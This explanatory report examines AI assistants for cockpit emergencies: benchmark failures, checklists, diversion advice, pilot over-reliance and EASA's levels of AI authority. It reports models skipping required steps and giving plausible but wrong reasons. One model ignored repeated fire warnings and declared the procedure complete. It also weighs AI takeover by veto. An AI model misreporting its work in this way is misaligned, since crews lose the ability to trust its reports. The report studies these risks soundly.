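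Some facts in the simulation are hidden, such as whether something is still burning, and the model can change them only by carrying out the necessary steps. To put out an electrical fire in the Cessna, for example, it must cut the power, including a standby battery, and use the fire extinguisher, after which the warning goes out.

Yuan and colleagues based each task's goals and 259 safety constraints on the manufacturers' handbooks. One constraint forbids opening the cabin vents before the fire is out. A run counts as a success only if the model meets every goal and never breaks a constraint, even briefly. They checked that a program that did nothing scored zero on every task and a reference solution scored full marks. They then ran each model three times on every task, for a total of 2,628 runs.

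OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, at 72.6 per cent of its runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Max each succeeded in about 59 per cent, and the weakest model in 12.3 per cent. The twelve models failed 1,604 runs in total. In two-thirds of these (1,068), the model achieved the procedure's essential outcomes, or critical goals, but left other required items undone. In 516 it missed a critical goal, and in 20 it completed the task but broke a safety constraint.

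GPT-5.6 Sol met all the critical goals in about 97 per cent of its runs, so it dealt with the main problem more often than the headline figure suggests. The unfinished items vary in importance. Leaving the cabin heating off after a fire may only make the flight uncomfortable, but leaving the standby battery off removes a backup the crew might need. Even so, an airline would be unlikely to accept a pilot monitoring who skipped an item in one emergency out of four.

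A high average is also little comfort if the model fails in the one emergency that a crew actually has. Yuan and colleagues therefore counted the tasks on which each model succeeded all three times. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 39 of the 73 tasks, or 53.4 per cent. If it had the same chance of success on every task, and each run were independent, the expected share would be:

0.726 × 0.726 × 0.726 = 0.38, or 38 per cent

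If the model always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others, the share would be 72.6 per cent. The actual figure lies between the two. Failures cluster in certain tasks, but the model is also inconsistent when it repeats a task. It succeeded in 42 of the 102 runs on the 34 tasks that it failed at least once.

Engineers can identify a task that a model always fails and stop the assistant from advising on it, but they can't do that with intermittent failures. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded all three times on 50.7 per cent of the tasks, so by this measure it was nearly as dependable as GPT-5.6 Sol despite its lower average.

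In 88 per cent of the cases where GPT-5.6 Sol left out a required step, it had carried out that step in another run of the same task, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of its omissions. Scores on a multiple-choice test of aviation knowledge were also a poor guide to performance in the simulated cockpit. Six of the models took the test, and two with about the same score differed in cockpit performance by a factor of more than two.

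The table shows how the two models with the highest averages did in each type of emergency.

| Emergency | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna: restarting a failed engine in flight | 10 | 73% | 100% |
| Cessna: engine fire in flight | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Cessna: engine failure just after take-off | 2 | 33% | 83% |
| Cessna: landing without engine power | 8 | 92% | 25% |
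| Cessna: electrical fire | 10 | 47% | 0% |
| Cessna: high or low voltage | 4 | 42% | 25% |
| Piper: engine failure in flight | 12 | 97% | 86% |
| Piper: engine failure during take-off | 11 | 91% | 73% |
| Piper: landing gear that won't extend normally | 3 | 44% | 33% |
| Piper: engine fire in flight | 4 | 8% | 67% |
| Piper: alternator failure | 5 | 93% | 80% |
| Piper: propeller turning too fast | 2 | 67% | 33% |

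Some of these percentages come from only six runs, but the differences are large. GPT-5.6 Sol handled an engine fire in the Piper correctly in one of twelve attempts. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in eight despite doing worse overall, so an airline couldn't choose an assistant by its average score alone.

### Mistakes that sound sensible

Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs of four models that show their reasoning. In 39 per cent of these runs, the model gave a reason for an action that contradicted the handbook.

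During an engine fire in the Piper, three of the four models closed the cowl flap on the burning side, but the handbook's procedure requires it to be open. This flap lets cooling air flow through the engine compartment, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reasoned that closing it would starve the fire of oxygen. In the Cessna's electrical fire, all four models sometimes opened the cabin vents to clear the smoke while the fire warning was still on. When the Cessna's voltage was too high, all four sometimes left its first set of avionics running because pilots need to navigate and communicate, although the procedure requires turning that set off immediately to reduce the electrical load.

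When a propeller turned too fast, three of the models made a more drastic mistake. They reduced the throttle and the propeller setting, found the propeller still above its speed limit, and shut the engine down. In one run the propeller was turning at 2,710 revolutions per minute, only ten above the limit. Under the handbook's procedure, the pilot next slows the aircraft and keeps the engine running.

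In an electrical fire, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made one such assumption and then misread the warnings that followed. It left the standby battery connected because that seemed right for normal operation, so the fire never went out. It checked the warnings five more times, and each check showed the fire. The model took this for a light that would stay on until someone reset it. It then opened the vents, restored the power and declared the procedure complete.

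As models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes may come with a plausible explanation. The weakest of the four models had 526 failed items with no visible reason, and the strongest had 114. Failed items with a visible reason varied much less, from 117 to 164 per model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the four, succeeded in only 40 per cent of runs on the types of emergency where the models shared these misconceptions, compared with 80 per cent on a comparison set.

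These results don't show how well a retrieval assistant like LeRAAT would perform, because Yuan and colleagues gave the models no text from the emergency procedures and no way to search for a checklist, and told them to rely on their own knowledge. A model with the handbook could at least read the correct cowl-flap setting. It is less clear whether it would also stop skipping steps, because the models often skipped steps they had performed in other runs. Researchers could test this by running the same 73 tasks with the right handbook pages, and again with a search that sometimes returns the wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues plan to release the tasks, which should make this fairly easy.

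The simulation also differs from an airliner's cockpit in ways that could help or hurt a model. The aircraft are simpler, and the models had a limit on turns rather than time, so slow answers were not penalized. But the silent captain never caught a mistake, though a real captain might have.

### Comparison with electronic checklists

An electronic checklist already does much of what these assistants attempt. The FAA notes that it may appear automatically when the aircraft detects a fault and may sense when the crew has completed an item, which reduces the time pilots spend looking down and the chance of error. The patent *Electronic checklist system* calls these sensed items closed-loop and the ones a pilot has to tick off open-loop. The patented system also includes checklists for situations that trigger no alert, which the crew must find themselves.

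Each procedure in these checklists has the same steps on every flight unless the airline changes them between flights. *Design of the Electronic Checklist on the Boeing 777 Flight Deck* (1995) presented this option as new. Regulators have certified such checklists for decades, but Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that EASA is still working towards specific requirements for AI.

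Electronic checklists are good at preventing skipped steps, the most common failure in AeroCopilotBench, because an unfinished item stays visible. A checklist also won't contain an invented reason to close the cowl flap. But which checklist appears depends on the alert, so if a leak of hot air sets off the fire warning, the crew will get the fire checklist. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) warned in *Electronic Checklists* that these systems "may solve some problems but create others".

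A language model could help most when a checklist has no answer, for example because several faults have conflicting procedures or the symptoms match no alert. It can also respond to follow-up questions, such as when a pilot in the fuel-leak scenario asked LeRAAT how long the remaining fuel would last.

The language model could suggest which approved checklist best fits the symptoms, and the electronic checklist could then display the exact text and track each step. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a partial version, in which a language model chose how to present each of the instructions that the researchers had written in advance. A model limited to choosing a checklist could still choose the wrong one, but it couldn't omit or add steps.

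### What a startled pilot can check

To check advice, a pilot has to keep it in mind while comparing it with the instruments or the manual. This relies on working memory, which startle impairs. Some advice is still easy to check. If the assistant reports that the right engine has failed, the pilot can look at that engine's readings. If it opens a checklist, the pilot can compare its title with the warning on the display.

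A wrong action in the assistant's answer is hard to recognise unless the pilot knows the procedure well. A missing step is even harder to notice, because an answer with nine of the ten steps reads as smoothly as a complete one. In a two-pilot crew, the pilot who isn't flying can check the answer against the handbook. A pilot flying alone would have to wait until the aircraft is stable to do this.

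Explanations are a limited safeguard against bad advice. Researchers at DLR, the German aerospace centre, found that pilots wanted to know why a system recommended something and what its limitations were. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* argues that this lets crews verify the advice against their own experience. Crews can catch a mistake this way if their experience contradicts the advice, but not if many pilots would make the same mistake themselves, as with the flap setting in Arnold and colleagues' study. Depriving a fire of oxygen also sounds right to anyone who doesn't remember the procedure, and a good explanation might make them less likely to look it up.

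Pilots could check the advice more reliably if the assistant displayed the original passage word for word, with the aircraft type, the page and any conditions that apply. It could also alert them when the search had found nothing relevant, instead of answering anyway. Schlichting and colleagues are working on adding a measure of confidence to LeRAAT. This would help only if high-confidence answers were right more often than low-confidence ones, which the researchers would have to show for emergencies as well as routine questions.

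Conventional software could do some of the checking. Many of the safety constraints in AeroCopilotBench are simple rules, and a program could compare every proposed step with them before the pilot sees it. For instance, it could reject advice to open the vents while the fire warning is on within a fraction of a second. But engineers can write such rules only for emergencies they have foreseen, and most of those already have a checklist. A language model can add the most when no checklist fits, but pilots then have no rule or manual page to check its advice against, and the risk of over-reliance is greatest.

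## Choosing where to land, and how far to rely on the advice

Once a crew have dealt with the failure, they have to decide where to land, and no checklist contains the answer. Landing anywhere other than the planned destination is called a diversion. The runway must be long enough for the aircraft in its current condition. At Sydney, for example, the crew wanted a longer runway than the one they had taken off from. The weather has to suit the equipment that still works, and the fuel has to last. If a passenger is seriously ill, the crew also need a good hospital near the airport. Their options change while they decide, because the aircraft keeps moving and burning fuel.

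Many airlines teach pilots to make such decisions with a method called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Collecting the facts takes time because pilots have to get them from several tools. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) quotes a pilot who said that FOR-DEC can take hours, so pilots with only half an hour of fuel left fall back on gut feeling.

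### Filtering and ranking the airports

An assistant can put these facts in one place and begin to sort them. DLR is developing one, the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), as a research platform. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) describes how it handles a technical fault. IPAS first shows what the fault means for the flight and what the crew now need from an airport. It then rates each airport overall, with coloured icons for distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. Pilots can open an airport's page to see the values behind the rating.

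A simple way to produce such a ranking is to remove every airport that breaks a hard limit, then score the rest. In this invented example, an aircraft has lost an engine and needs 2,000 metres of runway. The nearest airfield has only 1,500 metres, so the software removes it, however good its weather. Each of the other three airports gets marks from 0 to 10 for time, weather and runway, and the software adds them up:

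score = (time weight × time mark) + weather mark + runway mark

| Airport | Time mark | Weather mark | Runway mark | Score with time weight 1 | Score with time weight 2 | Score with time weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 12 minutes away | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 | 27 | 36 |
| B, 20 minutes away | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 28 | 35 |
| C, 35 minutes away | 3 | 9 | 10 | 22 | 25 | 28 |

For the same set of airports, the assistant recommends C with a time weight of 1, B with a weight of 2 and A with a weight of 3. The weight represents how much a minute matters, which is a great deal if a passenger is having a heart attack but much less if the aircraft is flying steadily on its remaining engine. In each case the recommended airport leads by only one point, which a pilot who sees only the ranking would not know.

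Zhang and colleagues' own assistant used a weighted sum like this, with many more criteria. It deducted more for falling short of a criterion than it added for exceeding one, so a very long runway could not easily make up for too little fuel. The formula involved no machine learning, but the number of criteria still made it hard to see why one airport scored higher than another.

Pilots could edit the criteria, for instance by accepting less fuel on arrival. Some relaxed them until the assistant recommended the airport they already favoured. They then took the recommendation as confirmation, although they had largely produced it themselves. One pilot could not get the result he wanted and reconsidered, which was a better use of the assistant.

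### HAIKU's re-routing assistant

HAIKU's assistant for planning and replanning routes asks the pilot for goals instead of individual criteria. The pilot uses an on-screen triangle to rank passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort", which concerns the mental demands on the pilot. The assistant then plans routes that favour the top goal and shows how well each route serves all three. Pilots cannot trade safety away, because every route must leave the legal minimum of fuel and allow a safe landing. The display shows this requirement as a grey bar fixed at 100 per cent.

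Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, compared three versions, based on categories from EASA:

- **Decision support** offered three routes, all favouring the pilot's top goal.
- **Cooperation** offered a single route when the threat was minor, and otherwise worked like decision support.
- **Collaboration** offered two routes. One spread the losses on the other two goals as evenly as possible, and the other weighed those losses against the gain on the top goal.

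In all three, the assistant could load the chosen route into the aircraft's flight management system when the pilot asked.

Six airline pilots, averaging about 9,000 flying hours, talked through a flight from Marseille to Munich on a mock-up, in four kinds of weather. They rated decision support the most useful and cooperation the least, though every version scored above 5 out of 10. The researchers had expected cooperation to improve decisions more than decision support, and collaboration to improve them most. The pilots' overall trust in AI stayed at about 2.75 out of 5.

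The study had six pilots, so it can show only a tendency. The versions differed in the number of routes as well as in the relationship between pilot and machine. In interviews, the pilots said they liked decision support because it gave them several options, so they may have preferred it for the extra choice. The study did not measure whether the pilots chose better routes.

Pilots decided fastest with the cooperative version. Hentati and colleagues suggest that pilots may have accepted its single route just because it was offered, even if it wasn't the best for them. That would save time when the route is good, but it would also make pilots more likely to accept a bad one.

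dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, describe the project's next steps as a study of how the pilot and the assistant could create hazards together, followed by a trial in a realistic simulator. That trial would need to include bad routes, because pilots' ratings of a well-behaved mock-up reveal little about what they do when it is wrong.

### Recommending an airport or supporting the pilot's reasoning

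When an assistant recommends an airport, the pilot starts with a conclusion and looks for reasons to accept or reject it, which Zhang and colleagues call backward reasoning. They proposed an alternative called continuous support. During normal flight, a table of nearby airports highlights possible problems in yellow or red. When the pilot reports an emergency, the highlights change to suit it. For example, a 16-knot crosswind may be harmless until an engine fails. This version never recommends an airport, so the pilot has to reason forward from the facts, ideally with a plan already in mind.

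The researchers tested both approaches with 32 pilots from four German airlines, all but two of them first officers. Each pilot flew a simulated A320 alone with one of four versions of the assistant, eight pilots to each version. The baseline version showed the table of airports with no AI help, and the others added recommendations, continuous support or both. All 32 pilots faced the same three situations: an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the Atlantic, and a power cut that closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing.

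In the Hamburg scenario, the assistant's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative, but many other flights to Hamburg would divert there too. When this happened in real life, Hanover ran out of room. The assistant did not factor in traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information shown in the table. The researchers counted pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic as over-reliant.

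| Version | Over-reliant pilots in the Hamburg scenario | Time saved after the engine failure, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

If recommendations had no effect, a difference as large as six pilots versus one would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But Zhang and colleagues compared each of the three AI versions with the baseline, and a standard correction for making several comparisons raises the figure to about 6 per cent. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that recommendations can make pilots overlook something. It is weak evidence that continuous support prevents this, because the differences between the AI versions could easily be due to chance.

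Half of the pilots with continuous support fell into the trap even though the assistant hadn't recommended Hanover to them. Its highlights may have pushed them towards Hanover by making Berlin look worse. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, and the assistant marked this in red. Pilots with the baseline version dismissed the wet runway or didn't mention it. One pilot who saw the highlight knew that the braking conditions were fine but looked at Hanover partly because red "doesn't look so good".

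Continuous support helped most in the medical emergency. Pilots who had used the table during normal flight had often decided in advance to go to Casablanca if something urgent happened. Those who then received a recommendation for the same airport decided an average of 82 seconds faster than pilots who had only the recommendation and still had to check it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

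The advantage was smaller after the engine failure. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reorient themselves. An emergency assistant has to handle this, because a diversion often follows a failure that has occupied the crew. It could show what has changed since the pilot last looked at the table, such as an airport now out of range, so that the pilot could update the plan instead of starting again.

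Thirty of the 32 pilots said they valued the quick overview of information, which even the baseline version provided. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Few asked how the AI worked, but many more wanted to know what its figures included, such as whether the time to an airport allowed for the approach. A designer could answer that with a clear label, which would take much less work than explaining the algorithm.

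### Relying too much or too little

Over-reliance means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An accurate assistant may still do little good if pilots often make either mistake.

Suppose an assistant recommends a good airport in 95 of 100 diversions. A pilot who always follows it makes 95 good choices. A sceptical pilot catches three of the five bad recommendations and finds a good airport instead, but also rejects ten of the good ones and replaces only five of those with another good airport. The sceptical pilot makes 85 + 5 + 3 = 93 good choices, two fewer than the pilot who never checks. If the assistant were right only 80 times in 100, the same rates of catching bad advice and rejecting good advice would produce about 88 good choices, against 80 for always following it. How much pilots should check therefore depends on how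 good the assistant is, which they can't learn from the few emergencies they will have.

These figures are invented, and real diversions are harder to score. Before the experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked four other pilots where they would take the passenger with the heart attack. The four preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife over Casablanca, partly because they wanted to stay in Europe and expected better medical care there. In the experiment, 14 of the 32 pilots voiced a similar preference, but 31 chose Casablanca because it was about ten minutes closer. Some who knew the region called their colleagues' reluctance to land in Africa unwarranted. A pilot who insisted on Faro might have been rejecting good advice out of habit, or might have known something about the hospitals that the assistant's advice didn't take into account.

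The Casablanca result also shows why agreement with an assistant is a poor measure of reliance. Seven of the eight pilots in the baseline group chose Casablanca without any recommendation, so the pilots who did get one probably didn't choose it because of the recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) avoids this problem by asking people to identify aircraft in ten scenarios, both before and after they receive a recommendation that may be right or wrong. The advice comes from what they believe is either an AI or a human analyst. Comparing the two answers shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind, and whether it should have. A diversion study could have pilots name an airport before and after they see the recommendation.

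Having pilots decide before they see the advice could also be a safeguard in a real cockpit. Earlier research outside aviation found that people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide first, though they disliked having to do so. Several pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study proposed the same thing. One captain compared it to asking the first officer for an opinion before giving his own, because a junior colleague may otherwise just agree. This approach suits a crew with twenty minutes to choose an airport much better than one that has to decide in twenty seconds.

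Researchers knew about over-reliance on flight planning tools long before language models. In 1997, Smith, McCoy and Layton compared three versions of such a tool with increasing levels of automation, and Zhang and colleagues consider their own result consistent with that study. They also cite several studies, including one by McGuirl and Sarter from 2006, in which people relied on advice more appropriately when they could see how confident the system was. In the Hamburg scenario, though, the assistant had no information about traffic, so a confidence figure based on its other criteria would not have warned the pilots.

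Explanations might help pilots decide when to trust an assistant, but they don't necessarily increase that trust. Ternus tested an extended version of IPAS, which also monitored the route during normal flight, with 18 pilots in an A320 simulator. Some saw more explanatory detail than others. Their ratings of the system's trustworthiness did not differ significantly, except that in the second session the pilots who saw more detail felt better informed about how far to trust it. In a later summary, *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, Ternus (2026) concludes that transparency helps pilots assess whether their trust is appropriate. Helping them do this is a more useful goal than raising trust, but pilots who feel able to judge an assistant may still judge it wrongly.

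DLR (2025) studied similar questions in a larger trial in Germany, testing an assistant called AIR-DA, the Airborne Digital Assistant, with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator from 29 September to 30 October 2025. Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed AIR-DA for JARVIS, an EU-funded project. AIR-DA helped with air traffic control instructions during taxi and take-off, with awareness and decisions in cruise, and with preparing for arrival and landing. Each pilot went through three flight situations, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions, measured workload and situation awareness, and asked how far they trusted the system.

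DLR announced the trial in November 2025, before it had evaluated the data. Neither its announcement nor CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* gives any measured effect on workload, awareness or trust, so they are not evidence that AIR-DA helps. CORDIS lists validation reports among the project's deliverables. The order of the flights will matter in interpreting the results, because pilots who have already chosen an airport in a given situation will probably choose faster the second time, with or without an assistant. If half of them started with AIR-DA and half without, the researchers could separate its effect from that of practice.

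### Does stress or startle change reliance?

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Hentati and colleagues varied how stressed or startled their pilots were, so their experiments can't directly show how stress or startle affects reliance on the advice. Over-reliance seems the more likely result, because startle impairs working memory, which pilots need to check a recommendation but hardly need to accept one. Zhang and colleagues' pilots also considered fewer airports when time was short. In the medical emergency, many looked only at the first airport in the list, whereas in the Hamburg scenario, with no time pressure, nearly all came up with their own options.

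But a startled pilot might also ignore the assistant, as most of the pilots who tried FOCUS ignored its tablet. A pilot whose attention has narrowed can easily miss a recommendation on a screen beside them. The same pilot could miss good advice early in an emergency and accept bad advice a few minutes later.

To find out, researchers could put all the pilots through the same failure, startling half of them and warning the other half beforehand. Some pilots in each group would then get a good recommendation and others a bad one. The researchers would need about 97 startled and 97 warned pilots who received bad advice to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 40 to 60 per cent.

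### US Airways 1549 and the value of seconds

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 with 150 passengers flew into a flock of birds shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River, about 8.5 miles from the airport, according to the NTSB's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). Everyone on board survived.

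The investigators wanted to know whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. CBS News reported that pilots in simulators at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse repeatedly turned back and landed at LaGuardia after losing the engines. In real life, an immediate return would have barely succeeded. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reports that Airbus also told the investigators a return was technically feasible, but judged that the pilots had made the right decision.

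Those simulator landings are better evidence of what the aircraft could do than of what a crew could have done. HeraldNet's *Safety board weighs lessons from Hudson River ditching* points out that Sullenberger would have had to decide at once, with little or no time to assess the situation. The test pilots were re-creating a known accident, while the real crew first had to realise that both engines had failed and work out whether either might recover.

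A later computer analysis estimated that the aircraft could reach a LaGuardia runway only if it began the approach within about sixteen seconds of the bird strike. The first ten seconds of a startle alone could use up much of that time. A crew that took 35 seconds to understand the failure and choose where to land would have been far too late.

The software behind that estimate computed a landing plan in under a second. An assistant could have proposed a runway while there was still time to reach it, but only if it had data showing that the engines would not recover. The NTSB (2010) reported that sensors on commercially available engines could detect a problem but could not identify the type of damage or advise pilots how to respond. The assistant's advice would have rested on a guess about whether the engines would recover, and the crew would have had to follow it without checking it.

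The consequences of a wrong guess also matter. If a glide back to LaGuardia had fallen short, the aircraft would have come down in a densely populated city. The river was easier to reach. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the NTSB's conclusion in favour of ditching over attempting an airport landing. An assistant that ranked only airports could not have suggested the river, and one that ranked every option by its best outcome would have put the runway first. To recommend the river, an assistant would have to compare how likely each option was to fail and how many people might die if it did.

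Continuous support might suit an emergency like this better than a recommendation that comes only after the emergency begins. During every climb, a display could show which runways the aircraft could still reach without engines and how many seconds remained before each one went out of range. A crew who had seen that LaGuardia was about to go out of range would already know, when the birds hit, that they had almost no time to turn back.

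## Who decides and who acts: ways of dividing authority

A display of the runways still within reach, like the one that might have helped over LaGuardia, leaves every decision to the crew. Other assistants propose an airport or even fly the aircraft to it. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, gives engineers a way to describe these differences by dividing the work a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can perform each to a different degree, so a cockpit may be almost fully automatic in one function and mostly manual in another.

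After an engine failure in an Airbus, sensors gather the readings, the alerting system identifies the failure and ECAM selects a procedure. The pilots decide when to begin it and move most of the levers and switches themselves.

The experimental assistants differ mainly in how far they go beyond analysis. A startle detector gathers and analyses data about the pilot. FOCUS compares the pilot's gaze with the flight data and marks neglected readings, but it doesn't propose what to do with the aircraft. LeRAAT and the assistants that rank airports propose actions. HAIKU's re-routing assistant also carries out a small action when the pilot asks, loading a route into the flight management system. An automatic landing involves all four functions, from gathering data to carrying out actions.

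A machine can influence a decision without making it. In Zhang and colleagues' Hamburg scenario, the software only analysed the data, but it marked Berlin's wet runway in red, which may have steered pilots towards Hanover. Pilots who keep the final choice can still lose some authority in this way, because authority includes the practical ability to decide as well as the right to.

### EASA's AI levels

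EASA classifies AI by how much authority the human gives up. The second issue of its concept paper on AI, which offers guidance and has no legal force, describes three levels. In a cockpit, they work like this:

- **Level 1, assistance.** The pilot takes every decision and carries out every action. At 1A the AI adds to what the pilot perceives or understands, and at 1B it helps the pilot choose what to do.
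- **Level 2, teaming.** The AI can select and carry out actions, but the pilot oversees it and can override it at any time. At 2A (cooperation) it helps with the pilot's own goal and follows a division of tasks set in advance. At 2B (collaboration) the two share a goal and an understanding of the situation, and can divide the tasks differently as they go.
- **Level 3, advanced automation.** The AI has full authority to decide and act. At 3A a human monitors it remotely and can step in, and at 3B no human supervises it.

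*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the HAIKU project, puts the critical threshold between levels 2A and 2B. No AI system in civil aviation yet negotiates with pilots, changes priorities and starts tasks on its own initiative.

The table applies these definitions to the assistants. The re-routing assistant's level comes from the HAIKU paper. The other levels are interpretations of EASA's wording, and a regulator might disagree with them.

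| Assistant | What it does | Level suggested |
|---|---|---|
| FOCUS | Directs the pilot's attention | 1A |
| Procedure finder | Proposes a checklist, which the pilot carries out | 1B |
| Procedure finder that also moves switches | Carries out steps while the pilot oversees it | 2A |
| HAIKU's re-routing assistant | Proposes routes, discusses them and loads the chosen one | 2A/2B |
| Automatic landing with an alert pilot | Flies the approach while the pilot oversees it | 2A |
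| Automatic landing with an incapacitated pilot | Decides and acts, with or without someone on the ground who can step in | 3A or 3B |

The last two rows could describe the same equipment, because the level depends on whether anyone can supervise it, and that may change during the flight. If a pilot starts an automatic approach at Level 2 and then faints, the approach becomes Level 3 even though its settings are the same.

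The scale also applies only to AI, so a landing system made entirely of conventional rules would have no AI level, even though it would have far more authority than a language model that suggests checklists. EASA assesses the danger of a failure separately from the AI level. For now, it will not accept machine learning in components that need either of the two highest assurance levels. An assistant that could take the controls near the ground would probably need one of those assurance levels.

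EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue, which adds guidance for Level 3. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. EASA published the proposal on 3 June and accepted comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) still called it a proposal in a paper prepared for a conference in early September, and any binding requirements will come through separate rulemaking. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez says that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, but EASA doesn't give that date in these papers.

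*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog summary, describes two ways of overseeing Level 3 under the proposal: either a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert, or a separate system monitors it instead. According to the blog, EASA would also let developers meet a slightly less demanding standard if their AI demonstrably made flying safer overall, except where a failure could be catastrophic. This could help emergency assistants, because certification has traditionally considered the harm a system might do when it fails but not the accidents it might prevent.

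EASA's announcement describes Level 3 operations in which the human is remote or absent. A startled pilot, by contrast, is in the seat with their hands on the controls but may be unable to supervise anything for some seconds.

### When authority changes hands

The simplest arrangement is to fix in advance what the machine does and when. A rule might allow it to pull up whenever the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Pilots can learn such a rule, and engineers can test it, because the pilot's state doesn't affect what the machine does. But the machine will then respond the same way to a pilot who is flying low on purpose as to one who has stopped responding.

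The pilot can hand over authority when they want help, as they do when they engage the autopilot. This keeps the machine from interfering with a pilot who is coping, but it fails when a pilot needs help and doesn't realise it. Pilots can partly avoid this problem by authorising some actions in advance, as the Pilot's Associate was designed to let fighter pilots do before a mission.

Under adaptive authority, the machine takes over more of the work when it classifies the pilot as impaired. This could help a pilot flying alone who freezes the way the French Bee copilot did near Orly. But it requires software that can tell an impaired pilot from one who is working hard, and nobody has shown that such software works in flight. It also makes the cockpit harder to predict, because the same event may lead to a takeover on one flight and not on the next.

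With two pilots on board, it is safer for the assistant to alert the other pilot, who can check on their colleague and take over if necessary. A false alarm then leads only to a quick check.

### Consent and veto

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* lists Sheridan's ten degrees of automation, which range from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. At the fifth degree, the computer needs the human's consent before it carries out its suggestion. At the sixth, the human has a veto, and the computer acts unless the human stops it within a limited time.

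EASA's levels don't separate assistants that act unless the human objects from those that wait for the human to agree. One of HAIKU's assistants for air traffic control towers suggests an order for aircraft to use a runway, and applies it if the controller does nothing for a short time. The HAIKU paper classifies this assistant as 2A. One that waited for the controller to agree could also be 2A.

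In an emergency, the pilot may be most likely not to answer when an assistant proposes to take control. Suppose the assistant proposes this in 100 emergencies and is right in 90 of them, and that the pilot answers in time in 60 per cent of cases and always judges correctly when they do. If the assistant needs the pilot's consent, it never takes over wrongly, but it fails to help in 36 of the 90 emergencies where it should. If it takes over unless the pilot vetoes, it helps in all 90 and takes over wrongly in 4 of the other 10.

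If startle makes the pilot answer less often, both kinds of failure increase in the same proportion. Startle therefore makes the choice between consent and veto more important, but in this simple model it doesn't change which is better. That depends on how often the machine is right and how much harm each mistake does:

veto is better if (share right × harm of a missed takeover) > (share wrong × harm of a wrong takeover)

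If a wrong takeover does ten times as much harm as a missed one, the assistant has to be right more than ten times in eleven, or about 91 per cent of the time, before takeover by veto is better than takeover by consent. A detector as accurate as Sharma and colleagues' would be right only about half the time, even if it checked for startle only after rare aircraft events. That might be enough to justify switching on a light, but it is far below what takeover by veto requires.

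In the model, every pilot who answers makes the right choice. In practice, startled pilots may agree to a bad proposal or reject a good one, so both arrangements would work less well than they do in the model.

### When there is no time to ask

Consent is possible only if:

time left > recovery + understanding + decision + action

The pilot has to recover enough to take in the question, understand the threat, decide and act, and the aircraft has to respond. In the table, one aircraft is eight seconds from hitting high ground, and another is slowly losing cabin pressure, with ten minutes left before lack of oxygen seriously impairs the crew. The times are invented, and those for the slow leak are deliberately long.

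| Seconds | High ground, pilot not startled | High ground, pilot startled | Slow pressure loss, pilot startled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Understanding | 3 | 3 | 120 |
| Decision | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Action | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| **Total needed** | **6** | **9** | **210** |
| **Time left** | **8** | **8** | **600** |
| **To spare** | **2** | **−1** | **390** |

Three seconds of startle are enough to make consent impossible in the first emergency. The startle may last longer, since students in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment took up to ten seconds to steer normally again. Pilots can overlap some of these steps, for instance by starting to pull up while still working out why, but then they are acting before they have really consented.

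Giving the pilot a veto doesn't solve the problem either. If the aircraft needs two seconds to climb clear, the machine has to start by the sixth second. The startled pilot needs seven seconds to recover, understand and decide, which is too late for an informed veto. In effect, the machine would act automatically, and only a pilot who wasn't startled could use the veto sensibly.

The slow leak leaves plenty of time to ask the crew. The assistant could point out the rising cabin altitude, propose oxygen masks and a descent, and repeat itself if nobody responded. But lack of oxygen slows people's thinking, often without their noticing, so with five minutes left, the crew may be unable to finish what would have taken them three and a half minutes at the start.

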